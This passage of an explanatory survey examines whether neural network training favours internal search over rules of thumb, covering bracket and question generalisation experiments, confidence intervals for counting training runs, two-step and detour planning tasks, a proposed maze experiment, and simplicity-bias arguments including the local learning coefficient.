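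Li and colleagues also tried to predict which rule a network would follow on the conflict cases only from how it processed ordinary strings. They looked for attention heads that treat a position differently when closing brackets outnumber opening ones up to that point, as at the third symbol of `())(`. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head rejected more than half of the conflict strings. But 32% of the networks that rejected more than half had no such head.

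The heads did not always cause the behaviour they predicted. Li and colleagues made every head spread its attention evenly, removing any pattern it had learned. This weakened the nesting behaviour, as expected, in networks with heads that focused on the offending positions in the conflict strings, but strengthened it in networks with heads that focused on all the other positions. The latter heads were a sign that a network had learned to nest, even though they worked against the nesting rule on the conflict strings.

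The analysis was repeated on 79 small six-layer language models that had learned the question task from McCoy and colleagues' study and differed essentially only in their random seeds. All formed ordinary questions perfectly, but on the conflict cases they again split into two clusters, one for each rule. Fifty-nine had an attention head in their first three layers that attended strongly to the main verb's auxiliary. Of these 59, 76% mostly followed the main-verb rule, and they made up 85% of all the models that did. These percentages imply that about 53 of the 79 models mostly followed that rule. Disabling the heads had almost no effect on the models' choices.

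A marker like this could help researchers sort hundreds of networks without testing each one on conflict cases, but they would first need conflict cases to check how well the marker works. It may also work less well in a new set-up. The chance that the predictor ranked a random nesting network above a random non-nesting one fell from 85% to 73% (guessing would give 50%) for bracket networks with a combination of depth and weight decay that was new to the predictor.

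### How many runs are enough

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) showed in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* that a single training run can be misleading, even with natural data. They trained the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another, varying only the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small final layer. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary test sentences. But on pairs like "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence does not imply the second, scores ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

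Even several runs give only a rough estimate of how often training leads to a particular solution. If 3 networks in 10 plan, the best estimate is 30%, but another set of 10 might have contained 1 planner or 6. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of shares that are reasonably compatible with the result. If the experiment were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true share.

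The most common formula assumes that errors follow a bell curve, which fails for small samples. If all 4 of 4 networks plan, it gives an interval from 100% to 100%, as though four runs had removed all doubt. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested several methods on simulated scores for language models and recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval. The same reasoning applies to counts of training runs. For a share p among n runs, the 95% Wilson interval is

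[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

It gives these ranges:

| Planners found | Observed share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 100% | 21% to 100% |
| 4 of 4 | 100% | 51% to 100% |
| 3 of 10 | 30% | 11% to 60% |
| 30 of 100 | 30% | 22% to 40% |
| 300 of 1,000 | 30% | 27% to 33% |

Taufeeque and colleagues examined four extra Sokoban networks and found path channels in all of them, which corresponds to the second row. This is good evidence that more than half of such runs produce path channels, but it is also compatible with a share of 60%.

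The intervals also show how many runs it takes to detect a preference. Suppose every network that fits the data either searches or follows a rule of thumb. If 3 of 10 search, the interval includes 50%, so training might favour neither. If 30 of 100 search, the interval lies entirely below 50%, which is good evidence that training favours the rule of thumb. A weaker preference takes more runs to detect. If 60 of 100 search, the interval runs from just over 50% to 69%, which barely rules out an even split. For Li and colleagues' 79 language models, the interval runs from about 56% to 76%, so training seems to favour the main-verb rule in that set-up.

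These intervals assume that the runs are independent. The 15 bracket networks in each combination shared five sets of starting weights and three data orders, so they provide less information than 15 independent runs would. An interval also applies only to the set-up that produced the runs. Even a very precise estimate from a thousand two-layer bracket networks would not have predicted what three-layer networks do.

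### The inductive bias probe

Training hundreds of large models from scratch would be extremely expensive. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) developed a test called an inductive bias probe, which needs only one pretrained model. They repeatedly train copies of the model on small artificial datasets and examine how the copies fill in the answers that the data leave out. This test is unrelated to the probes that read a network's internal numbers.

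Vafa and colleagues run one of their tests on a line of five positions, a simpler setting than a maze. The model first learns to predict sequences of the moves left, right and stay. If it has learned to keep track of position, it should treat "right, left" and "stay, stay" as equivalent, because both end where they began. To test this, they give each position a random label, 0 or 1, and train the model on a few sequences, each paired with the label of its final position. They repeat this with many new sets of random labels.

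They then measure whether sequences that end in the same position receive the same label, and whether sequences that end in different positions avoid consistently receiving the same one. Both measures are necessary because a model that labelled everything 1 would score perfectly on the first. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, a transformer scored 0.48 on the first measure and 0.68 on the second, while an LSTM scored 0.78 and 0.92. This difference was not visible in the original task, where the next move each model rated most likely was always legal.

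In their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. Its predictions for new solar systems accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. According to Newton's laws, the next position depends on the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Vafa and colleagues made 100 small datasets, each with answers computed from these quantities by a different simple formula, and trained the model on each one. The model often gave similar answers for orbits with very different masses, positions and velocities, and different answers for orbits where these were nearly the same.

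They also trained the model to predict the strength of the gravitational force, then searched for a formula that matched its predictions. Newton's formula is

F ∝ m₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies and r is the distance between them. Across five samples of solar systems, the search found five different formulas, all of them wrong. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not even depend on distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's formula every time. The transformer could therefore predict orbits very well without a bias towards the laws that produced them.

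This result also depends on the set-up. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue that part of the problem was the original model's input, which divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and left the model to learn which bins were close together. They used continuous coordinates and added noise to the earlier positions during training, then varied how many earlier positions the network could see. With 100, its internal state held very accurate information about the shape of the whole elliptical orbit, which is how Johannes Kepler described planetary motion before Newton. With only two, it held very accurate information about the gravitational force and less accurate information about the ellipse.

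Changing one setting reversed which description the network represented best, but this isn't clear evidence of a preference between equally good solutions, because the networks given more positions also made more accurate predictions. Liu and colleagues also only read the information from the networks, and didn't show that the networks used it to make their predictions.

Unlike the bracket experiment, the inductive bias probe measures how a trained model learns something new. To find out how often the original training produces a model with the same bias, researchers would still need to repeat that training many times.

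### From rules to search

These experiments concern rules for questions and brackets, and models of positions and planets, so none of them tests whether training favours search. But the method doesn't depend on which two solutions are compared. Researchers could replace counting and nesting with search and a rule of thumb that gives the same answer as search on every training example.

The conflict cases would be harder to interpret for mazes than for brackets. A bracket network that rejects all 1,000 conflict strings is almost certainly not counting, but a maze network that takes the right detour might have found it by searching or by calculating distances as Cohen and colleagues' path-finding networks did. Researchers would need tasks designed to distinguish search from these alternatives.

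## Designing tasks on which search and non-search solutions disagree

Psychologists have long faced the same problem with animals, whose behaviour doesn't show directly whether they planned. They therefore look for situations in which planning and habit lead to different actions. Several of the best-known experiments turned out to have loopholes, and a test for neural networks could easily have the same ones.

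### A choice in two steps

The most popular of these experiments is the two-step task, which Nathaniel Daw and colleagues introduced in 2011. A person first chooses between two options, A and B. Option A leads to state a 70% of the time (a common transition) and to state b the other 30% (a rare transition), and option B does the reverse. In either state, the person chooses between two more options and then wins a reward or doesn't. The chances of winning drift slowly between 25% and 75%, so the person has to keep learning.

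Trials with a rare transition are the most informative. Suppose someone chooses A, lands in b and wins. A habit strengthens whatever the person just did, so it favours A. A planner works out that B is the better way back to b. If both states had an estimated value of 0.5, and the win raises the value of b to 0.75, the planner's values for the two options are

A: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575

B: 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.675

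This is a search one step deep. The two methods predict different first choices on the next trial:

| Last trial | Habit | Planning |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, reward | repeat | repeat |
| Rare transition, reward | repeat | switch |
| Common transition, no reward | switch | switch |
| Rare transition, no reward | switch | repeat |

People's choices usually show features of both columns, which researchers have interpreted as a mixture of habit and planning.

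### Planning that barely pays

In *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015) simulated a planner and a habit learner, each with the settings that maximized its reward. The planner won on 55.7% of trials and the habit learner on 55.8%, while an agent that chose at random at both steps won on 50%. The task involves so much chance that knowing where the options lead hardly helps.

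Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2016), in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, found that planning brought almost no benefit in the task across a wide range of learning rates and amounts of randomness in the agents' choices. They found the same in two later variants of the task.

Because planning and habit earn the same in the original task, it is better suited to measuring a preference between them than to testing whether people plan when planning is worth the effort. People do plan to some extent in this task, but experimenters usually explain the transitions to them in advance, which probably encourages planning. When Kool and colleagues redesigned the task so that planning earned more, participants relied on it more, so people's planning also depends partly on the reward.

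### Habits that look like plans

Animals often abandon a demanding strategy that gains them little, so Akam and colleagues also simulated a version of the task with clearer differences. Common transitions happened 80% of the time, each state offered only one option, and one state gave a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%. These reward probabilities swapped every 50 trials. The planner was now rewarded on 64.9% of trials and the habit learner on 59.4%.

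In this version, however, the habit learner looked like a planner. It repeated its choice more often after a rewarded common transition than after a rewarded rare one, even though it was designed to ignore transitions. When it chose the better option, it had a 64% chance of a common transition with a reward (0.8 × 0.8) and a 4% chance of a rare transition with a reward (0.2 × 0.2). When it chose the worse option, both chances were 16%. Rewarded common transitions therefore came mostly after good choices, which the learner already tended to favour before the trial and so was likely to repeat. Adding a term to the analysis for the tendency to repeat good choices removed the false sign of planning.

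That correction doesn't help with two other strategies that Akam and colleagues describe. One of them uses the place of the last reward as a cue:

- after a win in a or a loss in b, choose A
- after a win in b or a loss in a, choose B

These rules match the planning column exactly, and an agent can learn them by trial and error without ever predicting where an option will lead. Only the last trial affects the choices of an agent using this strategy, so researchers can detect it by checking whether earlier trials also have an effect.

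The other strategy is harder to detect. The agent keeps a running estimate, based on many past trials, of which state currently yields more reward, and always chooses the option that goes with that state. It earned about as much reward as the planner, and its choices looked very similar. Akam and colleagues could tell the two apart by fitting a model of each to simulated sessions of 10,000 trials, but people in the original task complete only about 200.

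### Reversing the transitions

Both imitators depend on A always being the usual way to a. Akam and colleagues therefore suggested occasionally reversing the transitions, so that A sometimes leads mostly to b. The better choice after a win in a is then A in some periods and B in others, so no fixed rule based on the place of the reward works throughout. A planner only has to update its estimate of where each option leads.

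Akam, Rodrigues-Vaz and colleagues (2021), in *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection*, trained 17 mice on a task of this kind and recorded about 230,000 trials. Mice behaved very differently in this task than in a version with fixed transitions, which suggests the two versions bring out different strategies. An experiment with fixed transitions might therefore have revealed little about planning.

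The reversals also changed how planning shows up in choices. A planner that is still learning the transitions treats a common transition as evidence that its option leads to the intended state, so common transitions make it more likely to repeat its choice. This weakens the pattern in the table above. The last trial's effect on the mice's choices showed no sign of that pattern, so someone relying on the table would have concluded that the mice did not plan. Yet the model that fitted their choices best combined planning with habit, forgetting and a tendency to repeat earlier choices. Predictions have to come from simulating each strategy on the exact task, because a pattern found in one version may not appear in another.

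A complicated enough rule could still imitate planning here if it used both where the rewards were and which way the transitions currently ran. The researchers in the mouse study therefore also examined brain activity, and found that neurons in the anterior cingulate cortex predicted which state an action would lead to. By controlling these neurons with light, they found that the mice needed the region to update their plans but not to repeat rewarded actions.

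### Changing the reward or the route

Another way to expose habits is to change something far from the starting point and see whether the first choice changes. As in the nine-room maze, an agent that searches passes this test and one with cached values fails it. But one non-search method passes half the time.

That method is the successor representation. For each state s, the agent stores how often it expects to visit every state s′ from there:

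M(s, s′) = E[ Σ γᵗ · 1(sₜ = s′) | s₀ = s ]

Here sₜ is the state after t steps, and 1(sₜ = s′) equals 1 if that state is s′ and 0 otherwise. The sum runs over all future steps, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later visits count for less. The agent stores the reward R(s′) in each state separately and gets the value of s by multiplying and adding:

V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) R(s′)

In a corridor of three states, 1 leads to 2 and 2 leads to 3, with a reward of 10 in state 3 and γ = 0.9. The row of M for state 1 is (1, 0.9, 0.81), so the value of setting off from there is 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. The agent can instead accept a guaranteed reward of 5 in state 1, but it sets off because 8.1 is higher.

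Now someone places the agent directly in state 3, where it finds that the reward has fallen to 2. The value of setting off from state 1 drops immediately to 0.81 × 2 = 1.62, and the agent correctly takes the 5.

Suppose instead that the reward stays at 10, but someone places the agent in state 2, where it finds the door to state 3 locked. It corrects its row for state 2. Its row for state 1 still contains 0.81, because it has not walked from state 1 since the door was locked. From state 1, it therefore heads for the locked door instead of taking the 5.

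| Method | Reward falls to 2 | Door locks |
|---|---|---|
| Search | 1.62, takes the 5 | 0, takes the 5 |
| Successor representation | 1.62, takes the 5 | 8.1, sets off |
| Cached value | 8.1, sets off | 8.1, sets off |

Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, simulated both changes in grid versions of Edward Tolman's maze experiments with rats. The agent with a successor representation found the shortest path to a new reward but walked towards a new barrier instead of taking the detour. No choice of parameters let it pass the detour test. The paper also describes versions that reduce this weakness by recomputing M before each choice or by replaying past experience.

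A successor representation also depends on the agent's earlier routes, so the same method can do well on a test after some routes and badly after others. Menezes, Zeng and Cheng (2026), in *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations*, let simulated agents explore mazes before adding a reward. Agents whose exploration had ended at the future reward location learned faster than those that had explored at random or been steered to a different location.

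### Testing people for both changes

Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017) tested people on both kinds of change in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*. Participants learned two sequences of three images, each ending in a reward. They then saw only the later parts of the sequences, with either the rewards or the final images swapped, and said which starting image they now preferred.

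*Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* (Giallanza, Campbell and Cohen, 2024) reports that participants did well above chance after both changes, but slightly better when the rewards had changed. A mixture of planning and habit doesn't easily explain this difference, so the original researchers proposed a mixture of planning and a successor representation. Giallanza and colleagues later reproduced the pattern with a neural network that recalls individual past episodes, which is another possible explanation.

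Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues (2026), in *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts*, ran a larger version with 520 people and recorded their predictions for each strategy beforehand. Participants learned the best of four routes through ten states, experienced a change in the later part of the routes, and then chose again from the start. One type of change put a large reward in a state that someone following good routes would rarely have visited. A successor representation learned on those routes should give that reward little weight, because it predicts almost no visits to that state.

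The last column below shows the results for 130 light drinkers who did the task in a setting unrelated to alcohol:

| Change | Planning | Successor representation | Cached values | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New reward on a familiar route | adapts | adapts | fails | mostly adapted |
| New reward in a rarely visited place | adapts | fails | fails | mostly adapted |
| New transitions | adapts | fails | fails | mostly failed |

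None of the predicted strategies fits that column. Musial and colleagues found two explanations afterwards. Participants might have used a successor representation based on random exploration, which would cover places they rarely chose to visit. Or they might have planned, but learned about new transitions more slowly than about new rewards. The first fitted somewhat better, but the data could not rule out the second. People who failed the transition test may therefore have been planning with outdated knowledge of the transitions.

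### The same test for machines

van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020), in *The LoCA Regret*, adapted the idea for reinforcement learning. LoCA stands for Local Change Adaptation. The agent trains in an environment with two exits, one worth 4 and the other worth 2, and learns to head for the first from almost everywhere. The researchers then lower the first exit's reward to 1 and let the agent train only in a small area around it, which it can't leave except through that exit. Finally, they put the agent back in the middle. An ideal planner goes straight to the second exit, although it has not been near that exit since the change.

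Their score, the LoCA regret, adds up how far the agent falls short as it continues to train:

regret = Σ (1 − fᵢ) · Δ

Here fᵢ is the share of test runs that reach the better exit at the i-th check, and Δ is the number of training steps between checks. On a small grid, a program that learned a model and planned thoroughly with it had a regret of zero. One that learned the same model but updated only the value of its current square had a regret of about 1,700. Sarsa, a model-free method, had a regret of about 14,900.

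van Seijen and colleagues argued that the test could uniquely identify model-based behaviour, although they acknowledged that very different internal processes can produce similar behaviour. They also tested MuZero, which learns a model and runs an explicit tree search on it. On a task in which a car has to climb a hill, MuZero's best regret was about 2,200, compared with 7,300 for Sarsa. It did better than the model-free method but was well short of ideal, even though it certainly searches.

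In *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022) simplified the test and used it only to sort methods into those that adapt to a local change and those that don't. They compared three simple programs that all learned a model and did about equally well before the change. Only one adapted. Another updated only the values of squares it was visiting, so the values for the rest of the grid never reflected the lower reward. The third predicted two steps ahead on the assumption that it would keep acting as it had before.

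The researchers suspect that MuZero has a problem similar to the one in the program that updates only visited squares. MuZero searches a limited number of moves ahead and then relies on stored values, which stay out of date for places it has not revisited. Two other systems that plan with learned models, PlaNet and DreamerV2, also failed. Both went on overestimating the first exit if they kept their old training data, and forgot the rewards elsewhere if the researchers cleared it.

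Passing the test shows that a method adapts, but not how. Wan and colleagues mention learned features and reusable skills as other possible routes to fast adaptation, though they found no model-free method that passed. A successor representation might be another route, because only a reward changes. The agent would need to have explored widely, since if it had nearly always walked to the first exit, its representation would predict almost no visits to the second.

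### A maze experiment

A trained maze network is easier to test than a rat because it receives the whole maze as input, so researchers can move a wall without having to let the network discover the change.

In this hypothetical task, each training example shows a 5 by 5 maze with an agent and a goal, and the correct answer is the first move of the shortest route. Every training maze has a single best first move, which is also the greedy move to the open neighbouring square closest to the goal in a straight line. Search and the greedy rule therefore give the same answer throughout training. A lookup table is not a plausible alternative if the training set is large and the network small, because there are about five billion ways to place an agent, a goal and walls on such a grid.

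The trained networks then receive this maze, where A is the agent, G the goal and # a wall:

```
     1  2  3  4  5
1    .  .  .  .  .
2    .  .  #  .  .
3    .  A  .  #  G
4    .  #  #  .  .
5    .  .  .  .  .
```

The agent is at (2,3) and the goal is at (5,3), with the column given first. The greedy rule moves right to (3,3), which is a dead end. Even if the agent then turned back and made no further mistakes, it would need 9 steps in total. The shortest route takes 7 steps: up twice, right three times and down twice. Moving left first also takes 9, so up is the only correct first move.

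One such maze proves little, because the agent has three possible moves and a network that guesses will go up a third of the time. The maze has eight different rotations and reflections, and the chance of guessing the right move in all of them is 1 in 6,561.

A network could also pass this test without searching or guessing, by following the greedy rule but avoiding any square with walls on every side except the one the agent would enter from. In this maze it would reject (3,3) and go up to (2,2), which is closer to the goal in a straight line than (1,3). This rule only requires information from one square past the agent's next position. It also fits the training data perfectly if it makes an exception for the goal, because a dead end can be the best first step only when it is the goal.

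A deeper pocket defeats it:

```
     1  2  3  4  5
1    .  .  .  .  .
2    .  #  #  .  .
3    A  .  .  #  G
4    #  #  #  .  .
5    .  .  .  .  .
```

The square to the right of the agent now has an exit, but it leads only to another dead end. The detector goes right, while the shortest route starts upwards and takes 8 steps.

A better detector could fill in every dead end, check whether that had created new ones, and repeat. It would get out of a narrow pocket of any depth and never compare two routes, so deepening the pockets isn't enough. Researchers also need layouts without dead ends:

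```
     1  2  3  4  5
1    .  .  .  .  .
2    .  #  #  #  G
3    A  .  #  #  .
4    #  .  #  #  .
5    #  .  .  .  .
```

The open squares form a single loop, and both directions lead to the goal. Going up takes 7 steps and going right takes 9. The repeated detector finds nothing to fill in, so it follows the greedy rule and goes right.

The table shows each method's first move. The limited search checks every square within four moves and moves toward the one with the shortest straight-line distance to the goal.

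| Method | Shallow pocket | Deep pocket | Loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full search | up | up | up |
| Search limited to four moves | right | right | up |
| Greedy rule | right | right | right |
| Greedy rule that avoids dead ends one square away | up | right | right |
| Greedy rule with repeated filling of dead ends | up | up | right |
| Accurate map of distances | up | up | up |

The last row stands for networks like those of Cohen and colleagues, which gave every link a position on a map and moved to whichever link was closest to the goal. If the map's distances are accurate, this method gives the same answers as search in every maze. Researchers could look for mazes where the distances are inaccurate, but a network's map might be good enough to leave few of them. They would then have to look inside the network to tell whether it was using a map or searching.

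### Controls

Even with well-chosen test mazes, a result could come from something other than a preference. An experiment would need at least these controls:

1. Researchers should run every rival as an ordinary program on the training mazes and discard any maze that one of them gets wrong. The limited search, for instance, may fail on some. They should also compare the trained networks' losses, and not only their accuracy.
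2. The same network should be able to learn each solution separately. Researchers can train it on mazes where the greedy rule often fails, to see whether it learns to search, and then on mazes where the greedy move always counts as correct. If it can't learn to search even when it has to, greedy moves in the main experiment say nothing about preference.
3. The experiment needs many independent training runs.
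4. Researchers should write down each rival's predictions before the test and keep a category for networks that match none of them. Without written predictions, Musial and colleagues might have presented the explanation they found afterwards as the one they had expected.
5. An internal check should confirm the method in at least a sample of the networks.
6. Researchers should repeat everything with different optimisers and network sizes.

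The internal check could start from two mazes that differ by one distant wall. In the first test maze, adding a wall at (3,1) closes the upper route three moves from the agent, and the best first move changes from up to left. Both dead-end rules would still go up, because the area above the agent is now a closed room rather than a narrow pocket. If a network correctly switches to left, researchers can trace how information about the new wall reaches the output. In a searching network, routes should grow from square to square, as in the Sokoban networks, and interrupting a route halfway should affect the first move. In a network that uses a map, the new wall should shift the positions of many squares on that map, without any route forming between input and output.

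### When a searching network fails

Failures are the hardest results to interpret. A network that goes right in the first test maze may be following the greedy rule, or it may be searching too few moves ahead. The limited search in the table fails there because (3,3), the dead end, is closer to the goal than any other square within four moves. With a limit of five moves, the search would find (4,2), which is even closer, and so go up.

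Limits on search depth are likely in this experiment. If the greedy move is always right during training, a long search does not improve accuracy on the training data. Ye and colleagues' one-layer networks learned to search only as far as their training graphs required, and a maze network might do the same.

Search can also be unreliable. If a network traces each step of a route correctly 90% of the time, it will get a three-step route right in about 73% of cases (0.9³) but a seven-step route in only about 48% (0.9⁷). Unfamiliar layouts could lower these figures further by making the network's representation of the maze less accurate, much as Chess960 may affect how a chess network evaluates positions. A network could also find the right route and then not follow it, as Leela's network does in the puzzles where its late layers override the winning move.

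The pattern of failures can help distinguish search from non-search solutions. A search that looks five moves ahead goes the right way whenever the goal is within five moves, whatever the layout, whereas the greedy rule can fail on a five-step route. On longer routes, the layout matters for a limited search too. The four-move search fails in the shallow pocket but not in the loop, although the shortest route takes 7 steps in both. The four-move search still gives the opposite answer from the repeated dead-end filler in all three test mazes, so the two are easy to tell apart. To use such patterns, researchers would vary route length and layout type separately.

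Researchers can also compare the networks trained on ambiguous mazes with those from the second control, which were trained on difficult mazes and had to learn to search. If the networks trained on difficult mazes solve 95% of the seven-step test mazes and those trained on ambiguous mazes solve 5%, the architecture does not prevent a longer search. The ambiguous training might still have produced a short search, so researchers should also test both groups on shorter detours. In recurrent networks, they could allow more repetitions before the first move, since a network that searches may search further if it has more of them.

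Some networks will remain hard to classify. Counting them as non-searchers would exaggerate any preference for rules of thumb. Leaving them out could also distort the comparison, because weak searchers are more likely than consistent rule-followers to be among them. The safest approach is to calculate the result twice, once with all of them counted as searching and once with all of them counted as non-searching. If search is more common than rules of thumb in one calculation and less common in the other, the experiment has not established a preference.

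## Does simplicity favour search? Arguments and tests

Some researchers have tried to predict from general principles whether training favours search. Most of their arguments start from simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to fit their data with simple functions when complicated ones would fit just as well. If search is the simplest way to do a task, a network with this bias should learn to search. But "simple" has several meanings, and search is simple in only some of them.

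### A short program in place of many answers

Hubinger and colleagues give the best-known argument that simplicity favours search. Suppose an agent always faces the same long maze. It could store every turn, or it could store a general procedure for finding paths. If the route has 1,000 junctions with four options at each, the list of turns takes up 2,000 bits. The procedure might take up 800 bits, and would not grow for a maze ten times the size. A learner that looks for the shortest program would therefore choose search, even though the list also solves the training maze perfectly.

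They also argue that search becomes more useful as tasks become more varied. They measure the work of finding good behaviour in bits, where each bit halves the number of candidate behaviours that remain. Suppose training can do P bits of this work in total, and has to spend f(x) of them to produce a network that can do x bits of search for itself. The rest goes into tuning the network's habits for N situations, each of which needs different behaviour. Each situation then benefits from

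(P − f(x))/N + x

bits. Let P be 1,000, and suppose the ability to do 10 bits of search costs 500. With 10 situations, habits alone provide 100 bits per situation, while search plus the remaining habits provides 60. With 100 situations, habits alone provide 10 bits and the combination provides 15. Search comes out ahead once there are more than 50 situations.

Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions. The most important here is that every situation needs completely different behaviour. If stepping towards the exit works in every training maze, training has to find that rule only once, so a greater variety of mazes gives search no advantage over it. If the rule sometimes fails, search achieves lower loss than the rule, whether or not search is simpler.

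### The cost of searching

In *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022), Ivan Vendrov argues that a program's length is the wrong measure, because it ignores how long the program takes to run. Bogosort, an extreme example, sorts a list by shuffling it until it is in order. It is about as short as a sorting program can be, but it needs 3.6 million shuffles on average to sort ten different items.

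Programmers like short programs because their own time usually costs more than the computer's. Gradient descent adjusts a calculation of fixed size, which Vendrov roughly estimates at no more than 50 sequential steps, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of working memory. A network that contains a short program still runs the whole calculation, so the program's shortness saves nothing. Search also takes up steps and memory that better heuristics could have used. Since modern networks have many more weights than they need to fit their data, Vendrov sees little pressure on them to be compact.

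Vendrov allows for some exceptions. Randomised mazes may contain so few regularities that no heuristic needs less computation than search, and a bias towards short programs could then be decisive. Evolution may also have faced more pressure to find search, because a genome is too small to describe a brain in detail. The argument covers only search that compares many candidates. A network could still steer towards a goal as a thermostat does, by reacting to the difference between the current state and the desired one.

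Hubinger and colleagues expected a penalty on running time to disfavour search, because the penalty would reward the learner for computing useful heuristics in advance. They also conjectured that neither the smallest nor the shallowest circuit that solves a problem can perform search.

The amount of computation search needs depends on the problem. The path-merging networks that Saparov and colleagues trained could double the distance they searched with each layer, so 50 steps would be plenty for a maze. Chess needs much more computation. With 30 legal moves in each position, an exhaustive search three moves ahead examines 27,000 lines of play.

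### General-purpose search

John Wentworth (2022), in *What's General-Purpose Search*, replied that sceptics were picturing an especially wasteful kind of search, which generates whole plans and throws most of them away. Wentworth uses "search" for any process that accepts a goal from a broad class and returns a plan for reaching it. People who need groceries, for example, find a gap in their calendar, then pick a shop near where they will be at that time, without comparing thousands of possible trips.

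Wentworth argues that such a process can be both efficient and compact. It needs heuristics, but there are general ways to produce them, such as solving an easier version of the problem that ignores some of the constraints. Ignoring the walls of a maze gives the straight-line distance to the exit, which suggests where to look first. For the shopping trip, ignoring every constraint except the calendar suggests which plans to try first. A network that could generate heuristics this way would not have to store a separate set for every task.

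A search procedure can also call itself to solve subproblems. To plan a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, a route-finder may first look for one from Los Angeles to Sacramento, and the same procedure can find both if it accepts any destination. Wentworth adds that a compact method leaves more of a network's weights free to vary, so more settings of the weights implement it and training is more likely to find one of them.

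In the comments, Vendrov called the argument about general methods for producing heuristics strong and said the post had made inner search seem substantially more likely. But Vendrov thought reusing a procedure would favour search only in recurrent networks, presumably because each layer of a transformer has its own weights and would have to learn its own copy.

Vendrov still rejected the argument from compactness, on the grounds that large networks generalise because training with weight decay favours small weights, which isn't the same as favouring short programs. If a model like GPT-3 needed only a few of its weights, engineers should be able to shrink it to a tenth or a hundredth of its size, but they could only roughly halve it before its performance dropped sharply. Another commenter, Lucius Bushnaq, replied that a solution with half its directions free would already occupy a very large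 region of weight space. Those directions also need not correspond to individual weights that an engineer could delete.

The two sides partly meant different things by "search". The path-finding program that Cohen and colleagues extracted from their networks accepts any small graph, start and goal, and returns a path. It arguably meets Wentworth's definition of general-purpose search, but it never compares one route with another. So even if simplicity favours search in Wentworth's sense, it may not favour working out where several routes lead and comparing them.

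### Which kind of simple?

The nine-room mazes show how much depends on the meaning of "simple". A complete table for them has 32,768 entries of two bits each, or about 8 kilobytes. A search procedure could be much shorter, and the greedy rule of stepping towards the exit is shorter still. In mazes where that rule always works, the different meanings give these results:

| Meaning of "simple" | Search or the full table | Search or the greedy rule |
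|---|---|---|
| Short description | search | greedy rule |
| Few steps of computing | table | greedy rule |
| Small weights | not measured | not measured |
| Large volume of weights | not measured | not measured |

Hubinger and colleagues' argument applies to the top-left case in the table, where search competes with a large store of answers. When search competes with a rule of thumb that always works, a bias towards short descriptions and a bias towards few steps would each favour the rule.

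The results for small weights and large volume are harder to guess. A short program in a language like Python may not correspond to a large region of a transformer's weight space. And in Li and colleagues' bracket experiment, a penalty on large weights favoured different rules at different depths.

The mathematician Daniel Murfet raised the question of volume in a comment on Wentworth's post, where he asked whether a general principle of Bayesian statistics makes general-purpose search dominate. Nobody has proved such a principle, but singular learning theory, a branch of statistics, gives a way to measure the volume around a particular solution.

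### The local learning coefficient

Take a trained network and consider all the settings of the weights near its own. Let V(ε) be the volume of those with a loss within ε of the network's loss. The local learning coefficient λ measures how quickly this volume shrinks as ε gets smaller:

λ = −lim log₂[V(ε/2) / V(ε)], as ε goes to 0

If λ is 20, halving the permitted loss shrinks the volume by a factor of 2²⁰, or about a million. If λ is 25, it shrinks by a factor of about 34 million. A low coefficient therefore means that many changes to the weights have little effect on the loss.

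In the simplest case, a model has one weight w and its loss is w². The weights with a loss below ε form a range of width 2√ε, which shrinks by a factor of √2 when ε halves, so λ is 1/2. Adding a second weight that has no effect on the loss leaves λ unchanged. In a classical statistical model, where every weight matters and only one setting is best, each of the d weights contributes 1/2, so λ = d/2. *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains that λ is lower than d/2 whenever the best settings form a curve or a surface, as they do in neural networks.

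The coefficient matters because of a result about Bayesian learning. Suppose someone draws weights at random, with settings that fit n training examples well being more likely. For two solutions A and B with losses L and coefficients λ, the log odds of landing near A and not near B are approximately

n(L_B − L_A) + (λ_B − λ_A) ln n

Suppose search has a coefficient of 20 and a rule of thumb has a coefficient of 25. These numbers are invented, since nobody has measured either coefficient. With equal losses and a million examples, the log odds in favour of search are 5 × ln(1,000,000), or about 69 nats, which means odds of about 10³⁰ to 1.

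Now suppose the rule of thumb's loss is lower by just 0.0001. Over a million examples, this contributes 100 nats in its favour, which puts it ahead by 31 nats, or odds of tens of trillions to one. Over only 10,000 examples, the same difference would contribute just 1 nat, and search would still be ahead by 45 nats. The rule of thumb overtakes search at about 670,000 examples.

Simplicity can therefore decide between two solutions only if their losses are extremely close. With a million examples, a difference in loss of more than 0.00007 would outweigh this gap in coefficients.

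### Changing the coefficients

Wang and Murfet tested the theory on the bracket task, where counting and nesting both classify every training string correctly. If volume determines which rule a network learns, a change to the training strings that raises one rule's coefficient should make networks learn the other rule more often.

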